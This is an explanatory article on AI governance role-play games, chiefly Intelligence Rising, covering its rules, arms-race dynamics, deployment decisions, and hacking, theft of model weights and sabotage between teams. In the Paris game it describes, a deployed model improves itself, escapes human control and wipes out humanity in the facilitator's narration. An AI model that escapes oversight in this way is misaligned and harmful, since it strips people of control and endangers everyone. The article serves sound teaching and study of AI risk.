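# Arms races and armed conflict in AI governance role-play games

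## What the games are and how a turn is played

In an AI governance role-play game, people act as governments, AI companies or other bodies and make decisions turn by turn. The turns cover the years in which AI becomes powerful enough to transform society. Players describe their moves in their own words, and a facilitator runs the session, decides what the moves achieve and narrates the results. Wargame designers call this format a tabletop exercise. It falls between the decision game, in which participants read a short scenario and discuss how they would respond, and the full-scale wargame, which can run for more than a week and take a year or longer to plan.

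The main record of play comes from Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams representing the American and Chinese governments and large technology firms compete and negotiate on the way to radically transformative AI (RTAI), the most advanced level of AI in the game. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025), by the game's designers Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, compares RTAI's effects with those of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. A less advanced level, "transformative AI", would matter about as much as electricity or the internal combustion engine did.

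### Why use a game

In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019) argue for the method using five conditions that suit it. Three come from Parson, an earlier writer on such exercises: the key outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several parties, nobody has a clear list of the choices open to each, and many large and complex organisations may have to work together. From Armstrong, who compared forecasting techniques, they add that people should expect large changes and that the decision-makers should be in conflict. If only small changes lay ahead, a forecaster could extrapolate from history, with little need for a game. A contest between two great powers and their leading companies over a fast-moving technology meets all five conditions.

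A lone analyst has trouble predicting how events will unfold because each move changes what the other parties want to do next, and after a few rounds there are more possibilities than anyone can imagine. Avin and colleagues cite experiments by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on predicting decisions in conflicts. Both experts and novices did badly when the researchers only asked them to imagine themselves in the other person's position. When subjects played the protagonists and interacted with one another, their groups' decisions predicted the real ones much more accurately. This is decent evidence for role-play in general, but it only partly applies to AI, because those conflicts had real outcomes to check against and a game about radically transformative AI has none yet.

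In an older experiment, Cyert, March and Starbuck gave subjects the same data and got significantly different forecasts depending on the role each subject was assigned. Someone who plays a defence minister will therefore tend to read events as a defence minister might. This effect is useful for studying how rivals misread one another, but it is a problem for anyone who wants a neutral prediction.

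Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching game, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who add that its open-ended moves also make it useful for exploring plausible futures. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, where much of the work began, says on its *Intelligence Rising* project page that the game is also meant to make RTAI and its risks feel more plausible, especially to policy staff in governments and companies and to students of the field.

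### From free-form play to fixed rules

The first exercise took place in July 2017, when Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, tried out an AI strategy role-play with Shahar Avin of CSER. It had three players and, according to CSER, did not end well. Over the next two years Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher developed the idea as a free-form game, in which players chose their own roles and could try anything they could think of and had time for. They ran more than 30 events, with 3 to 70 participants each.

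Those early games had many more roles than the later ones, including health ministries, weapons makers, advocacy groups, academics and the United Nations. A game lasted four to eight turns of one or two years each. Players were supposed to pursue their role's goals within real-world constraints, but without being too cautious. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be something the player thought only 10% likely to happen. In one session, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035 in their game, unemployment was 17.1%, a small Chinese city on Mars was in preparation, and the press was reporting that somebody had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). The sources for those reports were between 25% and 75% confident that the system was safe.

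Free-form play was hard to learn from because the results depended heavily on the facilitator's own view of the world, and the scenarios differed so much that Avin and colleagues struggled to see patterns in them. It did help the designers decide which actors to leave out. Actors who could neither do advanced AI research nor directly govern it had few moves and tended not to change the outcome much.

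The first structured version of the game came out of a five-day workshop in Oxford in late summer 2019. It had eight players in four organisations. China had a president and a minister of national defence, the United States had a president and a secretary of defense, and Tencent and Alphabet each had a chief executive and a head of its AI lab. A second workshop followed in February 2020. Because of the pandemic, the team then moved the game to Google Slides and the chat platform Discord, and tested it online from April 2020. In-person play resumed in 2022, with players using the same digital materials on laptops or phones. The facilitators found in-person players more engaged and more inventive, since teammates who argue face to face come up with stranger plans, but they did not think the difference directly changed the stories that emerged.

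### The teams, the technology tree and the scores

Two of the four teams represent states and two represent companies. The American company is usually Alphabet or Microsoft, and the Chinese company is usually Tencent or Baidu. A team usually has two or three people. A government and its allied companies form a bloc when they act together. The rules do not require blocs, but players, particularly on the Chinese side, tend to gather at the same table without being told to. The front-runner is the team or bloc closest to RTAI, and the runner-up is the next closest.

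Progress in AI follows the technology tree, a fixed chart showing which research a team must finish before the next can begin. The online version reduced the tree to two lanes, one for AI that handles language and models the world, the other for AI that learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning) in increasingly complex environments. Each lane has four levels, and basic research at the fourth unlocks two systems that count as RTAI. One is AGI, which in the game means a single goal-driven agent. The other is Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a proposal by Eric Drexler in which general capability comes from many specialised services working together. The tree also contains safety technologies, which take up research capacity that a team could otherwise use to get ahead.

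Finished research unlocks products and capabilities that change a team's scores. The player briefing, Intelligence Rising's *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, gives examples from the first level of the language lane. A general language model earns its developer one unit of AI talent, a product that continues a user's prompt adds one to the budget, and automated propaganda adds one to soft power. Some applications also bring "concerns", which are predefined negative consequences that players can try to mitigate.

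The designers deliberately set the tree's schedule faster than their own median estimates in 2019. They wanted players to leave thinking that progress might outpace their expectations, and a short timeline also kept the geopolitics recognisable. To the designers' chagrin, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues put it, the faster schedule later proved more accurate than their estimates.

The scores are few enough to fit on one sheet.

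| Score | What it stands for | What it does in play |
|---|---|---|
| Soft power | A team's influence | Shapes public narratives, attracts talent, supports legislation |
| Hard power | Military strength | Backs military action against other teams |
| Cyber power | Capacity for digital attack and defence | Hacks other teams or protects against their hacking |
| Budget | Money | Strengthens the powers, hires talent |
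| AI talent (R&D capacity) | Researchers, data and computing power | Pays for research and products on the technology tree |
| Global stability | The condition of the world, out of 10 | Falls when AI causes harm that nobody addresses, or when teams act against each other |

Global stability is a score that no team owns, so it is easy to neglect. The free-form game had no such score, and the facilitator described how the world was doing instead, but the 2019 rules already had a "world chaos" measure for much the same purpose. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a typical decline in which global stability starts at 7 and drops to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, mainly because of unmitigated concerns or hostile moves between the United States and China. If it reaches zero, every team loses. The rules also set victory conditions, which are states of play that count as a win for one team. When a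 team deploys RTAI, a dice roll called a safety check decides whether the system is safe.

### One turn from start to finish

A turn, or round, represents two years and takes about half an hour. It begins with non-binding negotiation. Teams send people to one another's tables, or into private chats online, to trade promises, ask for money, propose joint research or find out what a rival is doing.

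Each team then chooses two policy actions, which it words freely. An action can be almost anything the team's real counterpart might try, such as a law, a subsidy, a recruitment drive or a naval blockade. The limit is meant to make attention scarce. A government that uses both actions to try to win an election has none left for AI that turn, and it gets only ten actions in a five-turn game.

Separately, the team must assign all of its AI talent every turn, choosing between basic research, which opens the next level of the tree, and products or capabilities, which bring benefits sooner. In the 2019 version, each unit of talent on a project gave the team one die to roll for it, so spreading talent across more projects lowered the odds of success on each.

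Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that teams may also hide policy actions or research allocations from each other, but the Intelligence Rising briefing slides require at least one of a team's two policy actions to be public. All teams commit before they know what the others have chosen, and the facilitator resolves everything at once. No team can respond to a rival's move within the same turn, so teams spend much of the game preparing for moves their rivals may not be making.

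In the facilitators' examples, which may not all come from a single game, four players try to gain a larger share of the world's research capacity. The American government offers more visas to AI researchers, the Chinese government invests in chip manufacturing, Alphabet opens research hubs in Europe and Africa, and Tencent sets up university scholarships and recruits through its video games. The Chinese government also uses its second action to secretly break into Alphabet's systems and watch its research.

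The facilitator resolves these moves by rolling several six-sided dice, and each 5 or 6 is a success. One die succeeds a third of the time, and three dice give about a 70% chance of at least one success. The facilitator also uses the scores for powers and budget to judge what an action can achieve, and some actions have to pass more than one test. If the American government tries to nationalise a technology company, for example, the facilitator may require an extra roll to represent opposition in Congress, or a contest of soft power to represent a challenge in the courts. The three facilitators report small differences in how they handled such cases, including nationalisation and the safety of advanced AI.

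Each team learns the results of its secret actions privately. The facilitator shares the other results with everyone in the update on the state of the world, turning successes and failures into a story about which technologies have appeared, what new concerns they bring and how far stability has moved. Every second turn, the American team also faces an election, which the facilitator settles with a dice roll weighted by circumstances such as the economy, unrest over unemployment and foreign interference. If teams have signed a treaty, the facilitator may add a defection check, in which each party secretly indicates whether it complies. The teams then start negotiating again.

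According to the briefing slides, a game has four to six rounds. CSER says exercises often span ten to fourteen years of game time, which is five to seven rounds at two years each. Much of the drama comes in the endgame, the last turn or turns, when at least one team is about to deploy RTAI.

### The study of 43 games

Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher facilitated 43 games of the online-era version between September 2020 and July 2024, some of them jointly. The games took almost 200 hours in total, or roughly four and a half hours each. Five took place at conferences, with 20 to 60 participants. The other 38 were for existing groups, including AI companies, think tanks and university classes, and had 4 to 20 players, usually 8 to 12. Afterwards Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated, led the three through a structured review. Each listed the storylines, strategies and behaviours that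 had recurred in his games, and the three then sorted their lists together into twelve clusters. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mostly describe how often something happened in words, such as "in quite a few games", and seldom give counts.

### Later versions and other exercises

In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", which reflects newer research on how to govern the most capable AI systems. They regard it as a significant change and left the games that used it out of the 43, so the reported frequencies describe play without it. Under the older rules, facilitators saw that players on government teams often struggled to invent effective regulation. The policy tree would help with this if it works as a policy counterpart to the technology tree, as its name suggests. At a participant's request, the team also built a separate mechanic for computing power, which the game had otherwise included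 in the general R&D score.

By March 2025 the companies in the game had also changed. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* describes a typical game as still having four teams, but gives OpenAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek as examples of the companies, and says Google or another firm can be added if enough people turn up. This partly corrects a weakness that Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge, that the older game followed big firms while start-ups were building many of the best systems. Microsoft was originally included because of its billion-dollar investment in OpenAI in 2019. According to Axios, a full game still takes four to five hours and an abbreviated one about three. A charity called Technology Strategy Roleplay, founded in 2022, now runs Intelligence Rising, which also exists as an educational board game and in free-form versions for large groups and for senior decision-makers.

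Other groups have built their own exercises. The Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences (HvA) hosted Age of Intelligence, a thirty-player game, in December 2024. Contrary Research has a five-team simulation that uses an AI system as game master and no dice. A 2026 documentary also titled *Intelligence Rising* features a different wargame, whose design the British Council (2026) credits to the technology founder Marc Warner.

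## Why teams race to build and deploy the most advanced AI

### How a team wins and how everyone loses

The Intelligence Rising briefing slides list two ways for a team to win. It can safely develop one of the two RTAI systems, AGI or CAIS, or it can raise its budget or one of its powers (soft, hard or cyber) three points above the next highest team's and keep it there for a full turn. Teams win individually, but all of them lose if any team develops an RTAI system without sufficient safety measures or if global stability collapses.

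A team that races therefore keeps the prize if it succeeds, but everyone loses if it fails. Holding back doesn't protect a team, because a rival's unsafe system ends the game for it too. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game implicitly zero-sum, though strictly speaking it is not, because everyone can lose. The teams share an interest in avoiding disaster but not in reaching the same good ending. One player, who had represented the American government in an online game, complained that the rules only allowed one party to win or all parties to lose, and wanted a version in which the teams could aim to win together.

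Designers of other games have run into the same problem. According to *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, individual win conditions encourage players to think they should hold the AI back but could also win by sabotaging someone else. The designer considered having no win conditions, which felt more scientific, but decided players need some kind of win to find the game satisfying. In *AGI development role playing game*, a variant that a player of Intelligence Rising wrote up afterwards, each group has its own goals and must keep them secret, so groups with compatible goals may never find out that they are compatible.

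The technology tree makes an early lead more valuable, because finished research opens up further research and sometimes adds to the team's AI talent for later turns. Under the 2019 rules, a fourth unit of talent added a fourth die, which raised a project's chance of at least one success from about 70% to about 80%. Companies therefore spend policy actions on recruiting researchers or poaching them from competitors, and they favour projects that increase their research capacity.

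Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies race ahead and create problems for states unless governments act early. The frequency of company races in recorded games is therefore weak evidence of how real companies would behave. But teams already raced under the 2019 rules, before the designers formalised the victory conditions for the online version. Avin and colleagues had played only a small number of games with those rules, but in almost all of them players put all the resources they could into more advanced technology. They did this even when the value of the next advance was unclear and earlier ones had proved risky or destabilising. Formal victory conditions probably intensify the race, but teams seem to need little more than rivals and a technology tree to begin racing.

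### Races between companies and between states

Gruetzemacher and colleagues distinguish three races: between companies, between states acting through companies, and directly between states.

When all research is public, a race between companies "almost always" develops, though this does not mean that almost all of the 43 games had one. Such races are especially likely when governments give companies broad autonomy and ignore the risks. In the United States, this decision often follows party lines and can change abruptly after an election. Gruetzemacher told Axios in 2025 that race conditions are "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States". The Chinese government rarely faces this decision, because state interference in private firms is more common in China and the firms represent the state's interests.

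If neither government intervenes, American and other Western companies are more likely to reach RTAI before Chinese companies. The Western companies often fail to deal with safety, and China sometimes responds with force. The race can be closer when only the Chinese government gets heavily involved, but the Chinese side still has to overcome the American companies' advantage in talent.

In most games, states race by supporting their companies. A government may back a company politically, fund it, buy its services or form a public-private partnership with it. This comes naturally on the American side because the government mainly cares about competing with China, and the companies' main aim is already to develop AI quickly.

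Direct competition between states occurs in "a large minority of games". Companies are better at AI research than governments are, so a state that wants to compete directly often has to nationalise one. Gruetzemacher and colleagues use "nationalisation" for public-private partnerships as well as complete takeovers. They also list partnerships among the ways states race through companies, so the two categories overlap. A single game could also begin with a commercial race and end with a contest between governments. For both reasons, the frequencies are not shares of a whole and cannot be meaningfully added together.

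Governments also have reason to fear a rival's AI even if it works perfectly. In the facilitators' experience, RTAI spreads Chinese values if China wins the race and Western values if the United States does. In September 2025, TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* described a later game in Paris, played by 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. This kind of rivalry became dangerous within an hour. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the facilitator warned that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

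### How companies and governments form blocs

The four teams tend to divide along national lines. The Chinese government and its company align almost immediately and effectively act as one player. The American government's players spend the early turns trying to persuade the American companies to join forces or agree on a strategy, and the companies often want something in return, such as favourable regulation. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, in quite a few games the American technology giants agree to develop lethal autonomous weapons in exchange for government resources. In other games they refuse, which they can do because they grow so large that their research capacity and cash match or exceed what the government can put into AI.

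By the middle of a game, these informal alliances tend to produce joint organisations. American companies might collaborate on safety, or a government and a company might partner to develop new capabilities. Late in the game, China often nationalises its company outright, while the American companies join a public-private partnership. In one of the facilitators' examples, the American government takes a majority stake in Microsoft's AI division.

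Complete nationalisation is easier for the China team, partly because the Chinese company is to some degree nationalised from the start. Players usually have it support the state on request, and the two coordinate their research throughout the game. An American takeover may have to pass the extra rolls for Congress and the courts, and by the late game the American companies have a great deal of money and soft power to resist with. American teams very rarely invoke the Defense Production Act, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe as a way for federal agencies to take control of firms critical to national security.

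Some of this difference comes from the assumptions of the facilitators, who decide which actions need an extra roll, and of the players. Most players come from Europe or the United States, and many are less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. The games reflect what facilitators and players believe about Chinese companies and the Chinese state, and those beliefs could be wrong.

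Nationalisation can change the race quickly. In another of the facilitators' examples, China nationalises Baidu, and the company's abilities increase China's cyber power and give it a decisive advantage. A team can also win with a large enough lead in cyber power, so nationalising a company can bring it close to victory without RTAI.

An American public-private partnership is a looser arrangement, in which the company often keeps the final decision on whether to deploy RTAI while the government provides military protection. The facilitators say AI companies generally come across as more irresponsible than either government, especially in the endgame, so this leaves the decision with the players who take safety least seriously. American companies also go behind their government's back much more often than Chinese companies do.

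The facilitators think that China generally has more success in organising its own side to develop safe RTAI, largely because it can easily nationalise its companies. They think nationalisation gives the best chance of a good result, especially alongside international agreements. This is plausible for coordination within a country, because companies under one government no longer need to race each other. But nationalisation alone does not address the race between the two countries, and a government that controls a leading company brings its military into the contest.

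### Safety work in public and in private

Companies in the game spend "a decent amount of time" persuading both governments, including the rival one, that AI and AI safety are important. They do this mostly during negotiations, but sometimes back this up by assigning researchers to safety projects, coordinating those projects with each other or setting up a joint safety organisation with a government. In almost every game, at least one team champions safety. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that this may come from the player's personal convictions or from a cynical attempt to gain soft power.

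Once RTAI is within reach, companies shift most of their research capacity, openly or in secret, to the basic research that unlocks the next level of the technology tree. They either ignore safety until the very end or try to get governments to pay for it. Just before deployment, they rush to assign researchers to the safety technologies they lack and encourage everyone else to do the same. Axios quotes the designers as saying that firms emphasise safety to governments while "often deprioritizing it internally".

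The facilitators call this hypocritical, and in some games it surely is, but a company could also behave this way while sincerely worrying about safety. If it funds the research alone, only it loses progress, while every team benefits from the lower risk of a shared disaster. Each company therefore has good reason to want the research done but to hope that another team does it. Even a company that intends to catch up later may be unable to, because the safety research available at the end may have been meant for a different kind of system, and the company may lack the time or technical skill to adapt it.

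### The decision to deploy

In almost all games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy RTAI the choice to delay. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team in the games they observed delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns. Many players already knew about AI safety, and some had been arguing for it while playing company leaders, so ignorance of the danger is a poor explanation for their decisions not to delay.

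The finding covers only the last step, when a team already has a finished system. In some games, teams agreed to pause before anyone reached RTAI. At least one case also doesn't fit the finding well. In an online game that Gruetzemacher facilitated, the China team spent years validating its CAIS system before full deployment. By then it had a decisive advantage and its American rival was close to collapse, so it had little to lose by waiting. The case suggests that players rush mainly because they fear losing to someone else.

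The format of the game probably adds to the pressure. Deployment comes at the end of a session of four hours or more, when players want to find out what happens, and none of them has to live in the world that results. The player who had asked for a cooperative win found it unnerving how easily a slim chance of winning had overcome the wish to cooperate. This player had realised during the game that survival should matter far more than who won, but had felt that acting on this would spoil a fun, competitive game. A real head of government would not have to worry about spoiling a game, but would face other pressures.

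The Paris game ended the same way. According to TIME, human-level systems were within reach by 2027 in the game's timeline, but no team spent anything on safety research that turn. One team later deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe. In the facilitator's narration, the model improved itself, escaped human control and wiped out humanity. TIME notes that the game's rules assume very powerful AI will arrive within a few years and is highly likely to be dangerous. The extinction is therefore weak evidence about the real risk, but the players chose to deploy after the facilitator had warned them of the danger.

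An experiment with no facilitator and no story offers a partial check on these results. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice also increased the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so players could not plan around a known final round.

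The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful and that attitudes to risk would help explain their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Participants chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. In an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, the most reliable predictor of a participant's choice was the opponent's previous move. In the fullest statistical model, the odds of a participant choosing Unsafe were roughly 1.8 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round.

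The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players in a pair had just played Safe, a player who was further ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one statistical model and not significant in another. Being ahead did not have the same effect on players who had just chosen Unsafe. These analyses were exploratory, so another experiment should test the findings before anyone relies on them much. The risk in the experiment also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an unsafe RTAI system in Intelligence Rising ruins the game for everyone. The experiment does provide some evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking even when they are not playing presidents or chief executives.

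### The safety check when several teams deploy

In many games, more than one team deploys. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that several teams "often" achieve RTAI on the final turn, and they call this "winners take all rather than winner takes all". It can happen when a basic breakthrough becomes public and several companies rush to turn it into a working system, or when a team steals the leader's research at the last moment.

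Each team that deploys RTAI has to pass its own safety check, and if any system is unsafe, the story ends badly. Suppose each system is safe with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that all *n* systems are safe is then *p*ⁿ. The values of *p* below are illustrative and do not come from the games.

| Chance that each system is safe | One system | Two systems | Three systems | Four systems |
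|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

With *p* at 0.7, a single deployment will probably go well, two are about as likely to end in disaster as not, and three will probably end in disaster. To keep the overall chance of safety at 0.7, each system would need a probability of being safe of about 0.84 if there are two and about 0.89 if there are three. If a careful leader's system has a 0.9 chance of being safe and a hurried runner-up's has 0.5, the chance that both are safe is 0.45, and no amount of extra work by the leader could raise it above 0.5.

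Treating the safety of each team's AI as independent is reasonable in the game, because each team rolls separately, but it is more doubtful for real AI systems. Two companies might use the same safety method, or one might be running a stolen copy of the other's model, and their systems would then tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the chance that both are safe would be 0.7 instead of 0.49.

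The same arithmetic helps explain why a team might deploy anyway. Suppose a rival is certain to deploy and both systems have the same probability *p* of being safe. The team values its own success at 1, a safe victory by the rival at *v*, and a disaster at 0. If it holds back, its expected value is *p* × *v*. If it deploys too, and counts a joint success as a full win, its expected value is *p* × *p*. Deploying is therefore better for the team whenever *v* is less than *p*. If *p* is 0.7, the team will deploy unless it considers a rival's safe victory at least 70% as good as its own, even though deploying raises the chance of disaster from 30% to 51%. A rival's success has no value under the victory conditions, so a player who follows them strictly will always deploy in this situation.

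Forming blocs can improve the odds of a good ending by reducing the number of separate deployments. If four teams merge into two blocs and each bloc deploys one system, the illustrative chance of a good ending rises from 0.24 to 0.49. A single joint project would raise it to 0.7, or higher if the partners took time to make the system safer, but a good ending would still not be certain. Even when every party had kept to an agreement to slow down until safety was verifiable with very high confidence, the facilitators typically rolled the dice.

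## Espionage, theft and sabotage

A team that is losing the race can try to copy the leader's research or stop the leader from finishing it. Teams mostly do this with cyber power, the score for digital attack and defence.

### How teams gain and hide cyber power

Teams raise their cyber power through policy actions, which they can fund from their budgets, and by developing certain capabilities on the technology tree. These capabilities include automated vulnerability discovery, in which AI finds weaknesses in software, and autonomous cyber weapons. A government may also gain cyber power by nationalising a technology company. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that new research and further actions let players accumulate more cyber power as the game goes on.

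Teams can do much of this in secret. According to the Intelligence Rising briefing slides, a team can take up to five secret policy actions in a five-turn game and also develop a cyber weapon in secret. In one online game, the China player built up a large cyber lead this way. After that game, Gruetzemacher thought a company with more cyber power than its own government could plausibly hide an AGI project from it, but that a dice roll should have decided whether the concealment worked.

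A team that hacks a rival uses one of its two policy actions. Allies who want to pool their cyber power for defence must also use an action. Because all teams choose at the same time, defenders commit this action without knowing whether anyone will attack.

### How the facilitator resolves an attack

The briefing slides contain no formula for comparing an attacker's score with a defender's. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that a gap in cyber power helps the attacker. They add that an attack can still succeed after defenders close the gap by pooling their scores, because the result depends on dice rolls.

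A hypothetical rule shows how much pooling might help. Suppose each side rolls one die per point of cyber power, with the usual 5 or 6 counting as a success, and the attack works if the attacker gets more successes than the defender. An attacker with 7 points then has a 62% chance of breaking into a company with 4. If the company pools its score with an ally's 3 points, the chance falls to 39%. But if the attacker's side makes two separate attempts at those odds, the chance that at least one works is 63%. Under a rule like this, defenders who match the attacker's strength are safer, but they still face a substantial risk, especially over several turns.

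### Watching, stealing and halting

Hacking has three main uses in the game, and the facilitators describe the frequency of each differently.

| Use | What the attacker gains | What the victim loses | How common, in the facilitators' words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching a rival's research | Knowledge of how close the rival is | Secrecy | "Broad use" of cyber power for espionage, more common from governments "but also common from companies" |
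| Stealing model weights or algorithmic secrets | A copy of the rival's work | Its lead, though it keeps the work | "One of the most common things seen in all games" |
| Halting a rival's project | Time | Progress | The runner-up attacks to stop the front-runner "in quite a few games" |

These descriptions overlap. The facilitators sometimes count theft and sabotage as espionage, and some of the attacks by runners-up are military. "Seen in all games" could also mean either that theft happened in every game or only that it was very common across the games.

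Watching rivals matters most when their research is secret. A team can't negotiate over a project it doesn't know about, and it may not realise that a rival is about to win. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that when research is secret, a team's chance of winning often depends on whether it can hack its rivals or keep them out. Both American and Chinese teams do this. In one of the facilitators' examples, Tencent is secretly trying to build and deploy RTAI, and the American government attacks the project with Microsoft's help.

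Model weights are the numbers an AI system learns during training. Someone who copies them can run the system without training it. Algorithmic secrets are the methods used to build a system, so a thief still needs computing power and staff to use them. The game mostly treats both alike, as stolen research. This probably makes stealing methods more useful in the game than in reality, where a thief might need months to catch up.

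Teams can also combine espionage, theft and sabotage in one operation. In another example, China and Tencent learn from public research or by spying that Alphabet is pursuing RTAI. They then launch a cyber operation to halt the project, or to be able to steal the result if Alphabet succeeds anyway. Alphabet would have trouble telling whether the attackers intended sabotage or theft, since both start with a break-in.

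States also use non-digital methods to steal secrets or sabotage research. The facilitators give the example of the Chinese government bribing Chinese nationals at Western AI companies to reveal secret research. They associate such operations with soft and hard power instead of cyber power, so a team that has invested heavily in cyber defence may still be vulnerable to a bribed employee. Avin and colleagues reported that players in the earlier free-form games also obtained information and intellectual property legally, by buying companies or collaborating with them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't say how often players use bribery or other non-digital methods.

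### From early spying to decisive late attacks

Early in the game, teams widely use cyber power to steal intellectual property and sabotage research. These operations are rarely decisive on their own, presumably because nobody has much worth stealing yet and the victim has several turns to recover. In the late game and endgame, cyber power is often decisive. Occasionally a team gains such a large lead in cyber power that the game ends before anyone develops RTAI. More often, cyber power decides the game by letting a team steal the leader's research.

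By this stage, one bloc often leads in cyber power and the other in AI research. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this split "surprisingly common", but the rules encourage it. The research leader wants to put its AI talent into the next breakthrough. The runner-up can win through a large enough lead in cyber power, and can also use that power to steal the research it lacks.

Stealing can also be much faster than catching up through research. Suppose a runner-up is two research steps behind and has a 70% chance of completing each step in a turn. It has about a 50% chance of reaching the leader's current position in two turns, and the leader will probably have moved on by then. Under the made-up rule above, a team with 7 points that hacks a defender with 4 has a 62% chance of success, and success could close the whole gap in one turn.

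Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that players were frequently surprised late in the game to find that years of successful research might be wasted because they had failed to secure their systems. Many players finish the game more aware of how much cybersecurity matters.

When a theft succeeds on the final turn, two blocs suddenly have RTAI within reach. The facilitators describe several possible results:

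- The theft restarts the race. If neither bloc does anything about the other's new position, both can deploy, and each makes its own safety check.
- The blocs start negotiating, since neither can now count on being the only one with RTAI.
- One side attacks the other, digitally or with military force.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't say which result is most common, but they think using cyber power late in the game makes a bad outcome for the world more likely. They also think a team that pursues RTAI alone should expect rivals to use it in response. Avin and colleagues noticed a more hopeful pattern in the earlier games, where players sometimes excused espionage and sabotage once a common threat made cooperation necessary. But if one side's RTAI is what the other side fears, the two sides may not see it as a common threat.

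The facilitators compare a major theft of AI secrets to Nazi Germany capturing Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, two main sites of the American atomic bomb project, in 1944. They argue that this was physically impossible, but that stealing AI secrets only requires moving information, and they consider such a theft plausible and arguably likely. Past cyber attacks give some reason for doubt. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, notes that attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations and have rarely achieved broad, lasting strategic results. In the game, one good dice roll can overcome both problems. Sulmeyer's point applies more to sabotage than to theft, though, because a thief only needs to get a copy out. Teams in the late game also have AI tools that most past attackers lacked.

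### Why players treat hacking as milder than military force

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that players in many of their games seem to think cyber power breaks fewer norms than military force. Several features of the game may encourage this view. Teams hack each other from the early turns, while military force often plays little part before the endgame, so hacking may come to seem normal. Attackers can also hack in secret and avoid a public confrontation. A theft leaves the victim's research intact, whereas a military strike can destroy data centres and kill researchers.

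Players of other wargames also distinguish between cyber and physical attacks. Jacquelyn Schneider, who studies wargames at Stanford's Hoover Institution, said in an interview published by The Record that players respond completely differently to cyber attacks on targets such as the electrical grid or military communications than to physical attacks. In *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, Jensen and Valeriano (2019) used simulations and surveys to test whether cyber operations push leaders towards military force, and concluded that they instead offer a way out of escalation.

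In the simulations described in The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018), by contrast, players facing a crisis were more likely to try military, economic or diplomatic measures before cyber ones. Authoritarian governments escalated to cyber measures 35% of the time, compared with 18% for democracies. The difference from Intelligence Rising may arise because hacking in that game can give a team the research it needs to win, whereas a government in a crisis usually wants a rival to back down and has many ways to apply pressure.

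### Why hidden cyber build-up is more destabilising

The facilitators found that building up cyber power can be more destabilising than building up military strength, even though players treat hacking as milder. They suggest this is because teams can often build up cyber power secretly, while military build-ups are inevitably public, and because players have fewer qualms about using cyber power once they have it.

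Both explanations are plausible, though the facilitators offer them tentatively. A team that can see a rival's military growing has several turns to strengthen its own forces or negotiate, but one that discovers a cyber lead late in the game may have one turn left and no good options. A cyber lead may also be a more credible threat than an equal military lead, because everyone expects the leading team to use it. The victory conditions don't explain the difference, since they treat leads in the two scores alike. Another possible reason is that a rival can use cyber power to steal the leader's research, while an ordinary military strike would mostly destroy it. A hidden cyber lead could therefore put a second team in a position to deploy.

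This finding does not necessarily contradict that of Jensen and Valeriano, who studied whether cyber operations lead to military force in international crises. The facilitators were comparing the build-up of two kinds of power during a race that one theft could decide. In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, Healey and Jervis (2020) argue that cyber capabilities can reduce tension under some geopolitical conditions and start a conflict under others. They are likely to start one in the endgame of Intelligence Rising, because the victim of a theft may believe it is about to lose everything.

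### How far the secret-action rule causes the deception

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that in most runs of the game, teams use underhanded tactics in private while publicly pretending to be honest and criticising other teams' unethical behaviour. They think this is to be expected in a zero-sum game.

The rules help to produce this pattern. A team with one public and one secret action each turn might naturally do something respectable in public and something aggressive in secret. The 2019 rules were also meant, in part, to explore why actors hide their research and how others respond when they suspect it.

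But the rule can't be the whole explanation. All the companies can act in secret, yet the American ones deceive their government much more often than the Chinese ones do. Players' beliefs about their roles, and how closely their interests match those of their allies, must matter too.

Some deception would also be possible without secret actions. Promises made during negotiations aren't binding, and teams choose their moves simultaneously, so a team could promise one thing and openly do another in the same turn. But its rivals would find out when the facilitator announced the results. Secret actions let a team keep up a deception for several turns, long enough to build a cyber lead or finish a hidden project.

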